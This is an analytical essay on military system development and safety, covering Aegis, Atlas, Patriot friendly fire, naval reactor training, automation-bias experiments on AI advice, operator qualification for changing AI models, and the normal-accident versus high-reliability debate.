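Wayne Meyer, the naval officer who led the development of Aegis from 1970, was more cautious. Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles so that it can defend a fleet against many aircraft and missiles at once. Meyer's rule was "build a little, test a little, learn a lot". His team tested the radar and computers on land and then on an old ship, applying what they learned from each step before committing to the next. The first Aegis cruiser joined the fleet in 1983, but how its crews would use the system in combat was a separate problem.

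Meyer had a single system, strong backing and 13 years in charge, so Aegis is good evidence for keeping one leader in place but much weaker evidence for a short deadline. His rule also made stopping less expensive, because a failed test meant abandoning one small step instead of a half-built base and a production line.

### Clare's case for delegation

In *Delegate to Innovate*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, retired Navy captain Thane Clare argues that the Pentagon innovates slowly because responsibility is spread among too many people. One under secretary oversees research and another oversees buying, while the services run most programmes. Many promising inventions never get from research to production because nobody is responsible for getting a particular one there. Each official sensibly avoids risks to his own area, which makes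 the Pentagon as a whole look timid. The average major programme now takes 12 years to deliver its first usable capability.

Clare sets out four prerequisites for success:

1. a military problem that has no existing solution
2. senior leaders who protect and support the innovators
3. an open-minded organisational culture
4. innovators with enough authority and reward for what they do.

His study focuses on the last of these. He wants the Secretary of Defense to choose a leader by name, take back the relevant powers from the officials who normally hold them, and give them to that leader for one system only. The secretary must then personally defend the leader. Senior officers did this for Schriever when General Curtis LeMay, who preferred bombers to missiles, tried to have him posted to Korea.

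Clare thinks a title alone is not enough. He gives the example of Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. The general in charge reports to the deputy secretary, but he needs the Missile Defense Agency, which reports to somebody else.

Rickover and Schriever are Clare's main cases. He adds Raborn's Polaris and the F-117A stealth fighter, which William Perry, then an under secretary of defense, supervised with a team of five officers. Clare says all four innovations took about five years, and thinks the time limit helped them succeed. Programme managers and political appointees usually serve four years or less, so no one person can take the credit or the blame for a project that takes 12.

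The best comparison in the study is between two tanks. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, backed a joint American and German tank called the MBT-70. The two armies had different engineering standards and ideas about how to fight, and the American programme manager had to get past layers of Army oversight. Congress ended the project in 1970. For the next tank, the M1, the Army's chief of staff told two generals that he held them personally responsible, one for building it and one for representing its users. The M1 entered service in 1981 and is still the Army's main tank. The comparison supports Clare's argument, although the M1 also did not have to satisfy Germany.

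Clare says the Pentagon could not run every programme this way and may still need general reform. He adds that concurrency won't suit every project, that five years may not be "a magic number", and that capable leaders can fail. Schriever himself later took charge of all major Air Force buying, including the C-5A transport aircraft. The aircraft eventually met its technical specifications, but its costs and maintenance problems made it a public scandal. Clare attributes this to Schriever having no equivalent of the Gillette Procedures for the C-5A and having to divide his attention among many projects.

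### Cases chosen because they succeeded

Clare picked his main cases from Cold War successes, which makes it hard to tell how often the method works. Suppose the Pentagon had given 20 leaders these powers and five had delivered on time. Someone who studied only those five would find a strong leader in every case, just as they would if all 20 had delivered. To estimate the odds, Clare would need to include everyone who received such powers and failed.

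Clare's explanation of the C-5A has a related problem. When a programme succeeds, he credits the leader's authority, and when a famous leader fails, he concludes that the leader had too little of it. He may be right about the C-5A. But since his theory can explain away failures like this, Clare needs a way to predict how much authority is enough, which he says becomes harder as an innovation becomes more novel.

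The five-year figure depends on where the count starts. Clare counts *Nautilus* from the Navy's decision to build a nuclear submarine, but Rickover had proposed a shipboard reactor in November 1946, more than eight years before it sailed. Atlas took a little over five years from Schriever's appointment, but according to Neufeld, the company that built it had been studying long-range missiles under an Air Force contract since January 1951. The F-117A relied on earlier government research into stealth. Five years may be a reasonable time to finish a weapon once somebody has shown that it is possible, but developing a new technology can take much longer.

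Some of Clare's examples don't fit the rule that one leader should stay until the system is in service. The M1's first programme manager left in 1977, four years before the tank was ready, and Perry left office in January 1981, before the F-117A had flown. Clare treats the Sidewinder air-to-air missile as a different kind of exception, because William McLean's team developed it in under five years without an official requirement or special authority, partly through unpaid overtime.

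Rickover's record was very good, but his wide powers also let him persist with the two-reactor plant for *Triton*, a submarine the Navy soon did not need. Clare's claim that Rickover "did not stumble" therefore seems too strong.

The evidence is better for the narrower claim that diffuse authority causes failure. Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* describes ELDO, a European organisation that tried in the 1960s to build a rocket from stages made in different countries. Its central staff could not award contracts or direct the engineering, and member states held back data it needed to fit the stages together. The British stage worked in early tests, but every flight that tried to combine stages failed. Europe's governments eventually dissolved ELDO and started again. A complex machine needs someone with the power to make the parts fit, but ELDO's failure doesn't show that the same person should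 decide whether the machine is safe.

### What the deadline left unfinished

Atlas met its deadline partly because the Air Force was willing to field a missile with known weaknesses. General Thomas White, then its vice chief of staff, accepted that the first missiles would "probably incorporate certain marginal technical features". The Air Force began flight-testing Atlas D, the version it meant to deploy, in April 1959. Neufeld records three failures in a row before the results improved. The Air Force activated the first operational squadron on 8 September, while testing continued.

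The missile was also dangerous to its own crews. Atlas burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which crews could not store inside the missile, so before each launch they had to pump in 18,600 gallons of it in under five minutes. A stray spark could cause an explosion. Schriever's office knew about the danger, and the Air Force soon moved on to Minuteman, which used solid fuel and had no tanks to fill. But crews faced the hazard for several years because Atlas was designed around the fuel available in 1954.

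This may still have been the right decision. If the alternative was a period when the Soviet Union could destroy American bombers without warning, a president could reasonably prefer a hazardous missile to none. That is a strategic judgement, and whoever makes it needs an honest account of the hazard from people whose own deadlines would not slip if they gave one.

Missile programmes developed ways to get such accounts, mostly because so many rockets failed. Johnson explains that vibrations could shake apart electrical equipment anywhere in a rocket, so specialists in one part could not solve the problem alone. Engineers began to test parts on shaking tables and trace each one from the factory to the launch. Inspectors watched and recorded manufacturing, and military authorities gave them their own reporting channels so that neither contractors nor officials could pressure them. Even programmes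 built for speed needed some of the recorded evidence and independence that SUBSAFE would later require.

### The 2025 acquisition reforms

In April 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons, saying the existing system was too slow and inflexible. The Pentagon published its plans that November. It abolished its traditional process for approving military requirements, which typically took years. It also replaced offices organised around particular systems with portfolios of related capabilities, each under a "portfolio acquisition executive". Programme managers' time in post and rewards would depend partly on delivering on time. Congress then wrote some of the changes, including the end of the old requirements process, into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

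Clare expects these reforms to remove some obstacles without solving the main problem, because the officials who used to fight over requirements will do so elsewhere. A portfolio executive's job also looks more like Schriever's later one, when the C-5A was among his many projects, than like his job at the Western Development Division. It is too early to judge the reforms by results, since few major systems could go from approval to service in less than a year. Earlier experience is discouraging, because government auditors found that the faster routes the Pentagon introduced in 2020 for different kinds of purchase had not meaningfully improved cost or schedule.

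The new incentives could make programmes safer or less safe. A manager who stays longer is more likely to still be in the job when a shortcut causes trouble, which gives him a reason to avoid it. But if his reward depends on the delivery date, he has a stronger reason to skip a test that might delay delivery, and the V-22's programme manager cut tests even without such a bonus.

### The power to stop

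Clare's proposal raises the same concern more sharply. He notes that only the Secretary of Defense can exempt an innovator from detailed oversight by several senior officials, including the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Cutting reviewers from 42 to ten does little harm if the 32 removed know nothing about rockets, but it can do a great deal if one of them is the only person with both a reason to look for a particular fault and the power to delay a launch. Clare relies on the secretary to choose a leader who can be trusted with risk, which is hard to judge until that person has had to disappoint superiors.

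When Rickover gave up on sodium-cooled reactors, he had expert engineers and a working alternative, and he expected to answer for his reactors for as long as they were at sea. Schriever had expert engineers too, and a backup missile, but Strategic Air Command took over the training and deployment of missile units at the start of 1958, so other people would have to live with what he delivered. A leader today might have the same powers as either man but only one design, a contractor who understands it better than his own staff does, and a new job waiting once it is delivered. If a test went badly six months before the deadline, he might not know enough to see that he should stop, and he might have little to gain by stopping.

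## Selecting and training the people who operate the system

When Strategic Air Command took over Atlas, it had to train crews to fuel the missile without causing an explosion. Training is also a means of control. An organisation that requires qualifications decides who may operate the machine, and what it teaches operators affects what they do in situations the procedures don't cover. Naval Reactors used training in both ways. The US Army's Patriot missile units taught their crews to trust the machine, and in 2003 those units shot down two friendly aircraft.

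### The naval nuclear route

Officers who want to run a naval reactor first have technical interviews with Naval Reactors staff and then a final interview with the director, a practice that continued after Rickover. Enlisted sailors do not normally meet the director. According to Duncan, enlisted sailors in Rickover's time spent six months studying reactor theory in a classroom, then six months at a prototype, a working reactor on land. Trainees at a prototype stand watch beside a qualified operator who can take over at any moment.

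A sailor who reaches a ship has to qualify again, because the plant is different and he has not yet shown he can run it. He qualifies for one watch station at a time by explaining the equipment to people who are already qualified, standing watches under supervision and passing an examination. A sailor who has qualified to take readings from the pumps may not touch the reactor controls. The boards that Rickover set up in the 1960s then examine the whole crew at sea. The examiners don't belong to the ship, so they have little reason to protect its reputation.

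Rickover went further at Shippingport, the civilian power station his office built. A utility company ran the plant, but one of his men was in the control room at all times and could order a shutdown. Most of these men were serving or former enlisted sailors with excellent records on nuclear ships. They still had to pass an eight-hour written examination and an oral one in Washington before they received a letter of qualification signed by Rickover. On watch they could not joke, chat or even update a manual. Rickover also arranged the shifts so that a watchkeeper did not always work with the same operators.

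In 25 years these watchkeepers shut the plant down only twice, both times in 1958. In one case a watchkeeper thought the company was cooling the reactor too quickly. In the other, the plant stayed shut until the company had corrected faults in its instruments. Rickover took this record as proof that an outside watchkeeper was no burden on a well-run plant. The record is weaker evidence that the watchkeepers made the plant safe, because a good plant with good operators would have needed few shutdowns anyway. Some of Rickover's engineers thought he gave the watchkeepers too much credit and the designers too little. He replied that one incompetent person could wreck a plant however well it was designed.

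### Why operators learn theory as well as procedure

Naval Reactors required operators to follow written procedures word for word. When Shippingport started up with a new core in 1977, specific people had to sign, legibly, that they knew each step was complete before anyone began the next. Six months of physics teaching may seem odd for people who must then follow the manual exactly.

Operators need theory because they have to choose the right procedure. Suppose a gauge shows the pressure in the cooling system falling. If there is a leak, the crew must act at once, but if the gauge is broken, the same action might cause the trouble it was meant to prevent. An operator who knows how pressure, temperature and water level should change together can check the other instruments to tell a leak from a broken gauge. Theory also helps him notice when no procedure fits. Rickover claimed after the loss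 of *Thresher* that no crew would follow a routine to its death, but this is reasonable only if the crew understands the plant well enough to see when following the routine would kill them.

Practice on a real plant also has limits, because nobody can stage a reactor accident for training. Simulators have a similar problem, because their designers must guess what an extreme situation would look like. Trainees learn theory partly to prepare for events they cannot rehearse.

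### The cheating at Charleston

In February 2014 the Navy disclosed that senior enlisted instructors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had shared the answers to a written examination that helped qualify them to supervise a reactor watch. By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors and had concluded that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years.

The Navy said that the reactors had remained safe throughout. This is plausible, because the instructors had also stood supervised watches and served on ships. But for seven years their superiors watched them work without noticing that some had not earned their marks. Either the knowledge tested in the written examination made little visible difference to routine work, or the superiors could not see the difference. Both possibilities are worrying, because the theory is meant for situations that are not routine.

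As with the false steel tests at Bradken, a dishonest qualification record looked the same as an honest one. The cheating was discovered because a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. Oral examinations and unannounced drills are harder to cheat on than a reused written exam, although they depend more on the examiner's judgement. The sailors' role as instructors also mattered, because an instructor who thinks cheating is normal can pass that belief on to every class he teaches, whereas a trainee who cheats puts one unqualified person on watch.

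### Patriot: crews trained to trust the system

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He explains that Patriot had to operate lower down, where objects were much easier to confuse, so the first guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

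That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi ballistic missiles that came too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. The Army emerged from the war confident in automatic mode. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew fired and killed both men aboard. Commanders wanted targets checked again before any further shots, so they had crews leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but with the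 system in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire. The system fired at the false track, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) adds that operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but operator training never covered this. The inquiry itself criticised training that consisted of "rote drills", and concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". US Patriot units had hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements.

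The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board found three weaknesses behind the shootings. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, as many exercises had already shown. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The operating method was largely automatic and relied on operators who trusted the software. It suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

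These numbers help to explain why trusting the software was so dangerous. Suppose it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. Crews would have thought it almost perfect, but over 41,000 sorties it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so almost a third of all alarms would have been false. To realise this, crews needed to know how few enemy missiles there were among the friendly aircraft, as well as how rarely the software erred.

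An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended running Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. But Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works and then stepping in at the right moment. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After long experience, Hawley was unsure what "adequately trained" could mean for such a job.

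He was surer about inadequate training. He wrote that if a crew does not know enough to question an automated system, the system is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the controls. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators how to check the software's classifications. Yet in fiscal year 2010 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

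### Aegis and the Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis system can also fire automatically, but crews decide in advance when it may do so. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how they write "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the system responds to a track based on features such as its speed, height and direction. A rule may only alert the crew, or it may allow the ship to fire unless somebody intervenes. The captain approves the rules, the crew tests them, and a key can block all firing whatever the rules allow. Most of the time, a person has to authorise each shot.

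Human authorisation did not prevent the worst accident in the system's history. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military identification signal, probably because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up one from a different aircraft. Others reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

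The ship's recordings showed that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian signal. The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that people under stress had fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. Aegis had the correct altitude and signal, but it left the crew to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The crew misread the data, and the displays did not make the climb easy to see. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore goes too far in citing the case as one in which Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected that identification.

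### Scharre's comparison of the two communities

Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre and was impressed. In his account, Aegis crews treated automation as a way to carry out the captain's intentions, and practised enough to know what each setting would do, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had deferred to the machine instead of using their own judgement. He concluded that similar technology can be much safer in one organisation than in another.

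The F-18 shooting fits this well. The Patriot officer misunderstood what "ready" meant under the combination of settings he was using. A crew that had written and tested its own rules would have been less likely to make that mistake. But the two communities also had different jobs. An Aegis cruiser has its captain aboard and a large team that trains together for months, while a Patriot battery could lose touch even with its own battalion headquarters. In 2003 the Patriot crews were defending against real missiles beneath thousands of friendly aircraft. Scharre observed the Aegis crews in training, which is much weaker evidence than combat of how they would behave under attack.

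Later events also complicate the contrast between Aegis and Patriot. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, during a campaign in which American ships had been facing missile and drone attacks. Both aviators ejected and survived. Aegis practice is probably still better than Patriot practice was in 2003, but a crew with good habits in using the automatic settings can still shoot down a friendly aircraft if it is wrong about what is in the sky.

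Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes a more radical view in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because time is short and the operator often has no more information than the machine. He therefore thinks commanders should decide beforehand how many missed threats and how many mistaken attacks they will tolerate, and build that balance into the system. In his view, operators should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing individual shots.

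The *Vincennes* incident supports his doubts about judgement under pressure, and Aegis doctrine statements are a version of the advance decisions he wants. His plan for the operators is less convincing, because it has them watch a system for rare failures, which Hawley thinks people do badly. Operators also sometimes have information that the machine lacks. A Patriot crew could have known that Iraq was firing few missiles and that the sky was full of friendly aircraft, even if the software gave this too little weight.

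### Experiments on over-reliance

Crews can go wrong by accepting bad advice from a machine (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion). Lewis (2019), in *AI Safety*, a study for the Navy, wanted a "Goldilocks" level of trust, neither too high nor too low. Accident reports can't show how common either mistake is, because investigators rarely study the occasions when nothing went wrong. Experiments can, but their participants don't face the life-or-death consequences that crews can face.

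*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of the military-style experiments described here, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right.

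People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent for those with a modest amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. The rate also depended on skill at the task. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right.

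If the curve is real, a short introductory course could make soldiers rely on AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the evidence for this is limited. The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who choose to learn about it may differ in other ways. Very few participants knew a lot about AI, with only 25 answering both knowledge questions correctly.

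Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they looked at easier rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could have noticed. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI, they estimated that cadets followed the bad advice 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was not, whereas the description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

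This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's teaching caused the difference. The academy selects its students, and these cadets volunteered for a little course credit. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's mistakes, and the cadets in 2025. Cadets were also far more accurate in practice, at 77 per cent against 52 per cent, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that advantage.

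Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice. The AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so this would mean that people rejected roughly nine in every ten correct suggestions. The figure is therefore hard to accept as a measure of distrust, and it probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

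Neither experiment involved officers doing their real jobs, and the adviser offered only an identification. A language model can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, which might make the error more persuasive or give an alert reader something to check. Better models may make people less likely to catch an error, because someone who has seen 500 correct answers has little reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when advice was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

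### Who gets AI training now

West Point now teaches every cadet to work with AI tools and offers more advanced study to some. For military personnel more broadly, *An AI-Ready Military Workforce* (Cruickshank, 2023) proposes different training for five groups: ordinary users, leaders and buyers, technicians who maintain models, specialists who adapt them to a unit's problems, and a small number of experts. Ordinary users would learn roughly how the technology works and how to tell when it is malfunctioning.

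By 2023 the Army had courses for several of these groups. Technicians learned programming, cloud computing and how to make simple changes to models, then went to a job where they could practise. Some junior officers took master's degrees in AI-related subjects. Military intelligence warrant officers, who are technical specialists, learned to recognise when an AI system goes wrong. The Pentagon's AI office was also trying out a course for senior leaders. Cruickshank suggested teaching ordinary users, the largest group, by adding lessons to the training soldiers already get with new equipment.

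He compares this arrangement to military medicine, in which every soldier learns first aid and only a few people become surgeons. The comparison holds for cost, since an army can't afford to send everyone to graduate school, but it is weaker for diagnosis. A soldier can usually see that a comrade is bleeding. An analyst may not notice that a clear, well-written summary of an intelligence report is false, so the person with the least training has to make the hardest diagnosis.

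Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It sensibly urges states to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand what they can and cannot do, but it does not require anyone to pass an examination before using a model. On a submarine, crew members must qualify before they can operate the reactor controls. Santoro notes that the Pentagon has begun rolling out AI for broad use, and it is much harder to restrict access to a tool that is meant to help everybody.

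### Qualifying on a system that changes

A reactor operator learns physics because it lets him predict what the plant will do, and the physics will be the same next year. An AI user can learn how a model produces text and why it sometimes invents facts, but he cannot use this general knowledge to determine whether a particular fact is invented. He cannot follow the model's reasoning step by step, as an operator can trace water through pipes, and the model's explanation of an answer may not describe how the model reached it.

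Qualification would therefore have to depend more on how the person performs with the system. An examiner could plant errors in realistic tasks and count how many the trainee accepted. Hawley similarly recommends giving Patriot crews "tough cases" that teach them through experience when to trust the machine and when to look more closely. The examination should also include correct advice that looks surprising, because otherwise a trainee could pass by rejecting everything.

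Testing trainees with planted errors would show far more about their ability than attendance at a course, but a convincing test would take time. To be 95 per cent confident that a trainee accepts fewer than one wrong answer in 20, an examiner would have to plant about 59 errors, and the trainee would have to catch them all. The errors would also have to resemble those the model makes in service, because a trainee who is good at spotting invented place names may still miss a faulty assumption in a plan.

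When the supplier updates the model, the new version may make fewer mistakes but also different ones, and the operator learned when to be suspicious by using the old version. SUBSAFE requires a valve to be recertified after a mechanic opens it. A military service could similarly make an operator's qualification valid only for the version on which they earned it. A small update might require an hour with examples of what had changed, and a large one a new examination.

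Requalifying crews for each new version would be a nuisance for a program that summarises emails, and a service could reasonably exempt such a program. Without requalification, though, the crew of a system that recommends targets would be relying on outdated instincts without knowing it. If the supplier releases new versions faster than the service can requalify its crews, the service needs the power to keep using the old version until they are ready.

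## Can good organisation prevent accidents?

Strict certification, independent engineers and trained crews are worthwhile only if a well-run organisation can stop a dangerous machine from causing a catastrophe. American social scientists disagreed in the 1980s about whether it can. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed bound to have such accidents and found that they mostly hadn't. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides, because nobody has ever set one off by accident, but people have come close.

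### Perrow's argument that some accidents are normal

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down as it should, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators had all served in the nuclear Navy, where they had learned to fear overfilling the cooling system. When an instrument suggested there was too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

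None of these failures was dramatic by itself. Perrow attributed the disaster to two features of the plant. It was interactively complex, meaning its parts could affect one another in ways that nobody had planned or could easily see. It was also tightly coupled, so one event led quickly to the next and left little time to think. He used the term "normal accident" for an unforeseeable accident that arises from interactions within such a system. By "normal" he meant that these accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they happen often.

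His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every large system has small failures, because no design, part, procedure or operator is perfect.
2. In an interactively complex system, some of these failures will eventually combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand at the time.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble will spread before anyone can stop it.
4. Extra safeguards don't remove the problem, because backups and alarms add complexity and encourage people to take more risks.
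5. Better management doesn't remove it either. Complexity calls for people on the spot to use their judgement, whereas tight coupling calls for central control and exact obedience, and no organisation can fully have both.

Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, accepted that regulation, design and training can always do more to prevent serious accidents. But he thought some systems that could cause catastrophe "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort", and that society should do without them.

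The word "inevitable" makes this conclusion sound stronger than it is. If a plant has a constant 1-in-50 chance of disaster each year, a disaster is inevitable in the long run. The same is true if the chance is one in a million, but the plant will almost certainly close first. A government deciding whether to keep a technology needs to know the rate of disasters, which Perrow's premises don't give.

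### What the Berkeley researchers saw on aircraft carriers

The Berkeley group, led by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the national air traffic control system and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear power station. They were looking for organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than their opportunities for failure would suggest, and came to call them high reliability organisations. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalled that formal interviews and questionnaires soon proved of little use, because researchers have to know something about an organisation before they can ask sensible questions. The group relied on long case studies instead.

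For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed the carriers *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. A carrier launches and recovers jets from a short, moving runway, among fuel and live bombs. Much of the crew is about 20 years old, and almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months. The researchers thought that experienced petty officers, who moved between similar ships, kept the necessary knowledge alive. They compared the ship to a huge school, in which nearly everyone was teaching someone else while learning the next job.

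They had expected to see a strict hierarchy, and on paper there was one. But during flight operations even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flying if he saw a danger, without asking anyone first. His superiors might question his judgement later, but they would not punish him for being wrong. If a sailor sees a loose tool in the path of a jet that is about to land, the jet will be down before the news can reach the captain through the chain of command. The sailor therefore has authority over the flight deck for those few seconds, and ordinary rank applies again once the deck is clear. Planning for the next day's flights was similar, though less abrupt. Officers from different units argued until they agreed, and a senior officer decided only when they couldn't.

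Carriers also relied on many people checking the same thing. When a jet lands, its hook catches a cable attached to machinery that the crew must set for the aircraft's weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the hook, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people listened as operators called out the settings. By April 1987, *Enterprise*'s crews had made about a million settings without a recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors remembered perhaps six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, and Rochlin and colleagues used this to estimate an error rate of about one in a million.

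This performance depended on practice. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the ship had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers could see that the risks were higher. Excellent work on the flight deck evidently did not rule out mistakes on the bridge. *Enterprise* itself ran onto a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that the Navy had contributed by packing two exercises into one.

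### Five habits of reliable organisations

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who soon joined the group, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to turn this research into advice for businesses. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, list five habits:

1. Preoccupation with failure: people report small errors, and treat long success as a reason to worry about complacency.
2. Reluctance to simplify: they look for evidence against the comfortable explanation.
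3. Sensitivity to operations: they keep track of what the system is doing from minute to minute.
4. Commitment to resilience: they build up spare skills and practise recovering from surprises.
5. Deference to expertise: when trouble comes, the decision goes to whoever knows most about it, whatever their rank.

These habits are appealing because they seem to be what the shuttle managers lacked. The managers who treated foam strikes as a maintenance matter were neither preoccupied with failure nor very reluctant to simplify. But almost any accident will reveal a warning that somebody missed or an expert whom nobody asked, so finding that one of the habits was missing is a weak test of whether they prevent accidents.

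The Berkeley researchers' case that good organisation can prevent accidents depends on four claims: that the organisations they studied had unusually good records, that these organisations' technology was as complex and tightly coupled as Perrow's theory requires, that their habits caused the good records, and that other organisations could adopt those habits with similar results. The researchers had the best evidence for the first claim, and critics have concentrated on the other three.

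### Leveson's criticism of both theories

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, thought that both camps had misunderstood engineering. Perrow had charted whole industries by complexity and coupling, putting aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous and manufacturing among the least. Yet airliners rarely crash, while oil refineries and chemical plants, which are a kind of manufacturing, have had many accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by its accident record, in which case his chart could not also explain that record.

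The deeper problem, in Leveson and colleagues' view, is that engineers can choose, within limits, how complex and tightly coupled a system is, so these properties aren't fixed for a whole industry. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow was right that backups can fail together, as two rubber seals did on the space shuttle Challenger, but engineers can also remove a hazard altogether or simplify a design. Rickover did this when he replaced the sodium coolant in *Seawolf*'s reactor with water, which made the reactor easier to repair.

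Perrow's own examples show how hard it is to classify an accident as a normal accident. In his 2011 article he presented Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear accident of that year, as the kind of disaster that normal accidents produce. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he wrote that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident, so both were preventable. He still wanted to abandon existing nuclear plants because of what an accident could do. That may be a good policy, but it would follow from the size of the possible disaster and ordinary human failings, without the theory of normal accidents.

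Leveson and colleagues criticised the Berkeley research just as strongly. They argued that most of the systems the group had studied were neither very complex nor tightly coupled by an engineer's definitions. La Porte himself had written that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. Their technology also changed slowly, so they could learn from experience. The researchers had also watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather without losing a battle.

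Even the junior sailor's power to stop the flight deck is a special case. He can only make the situation safer, because a jet that doesn't land can usually go round again. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with a busy airport, where a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off. When no action is plainly safe, the person who spots a problem may not know enough about the rest of the system to choose the right response.

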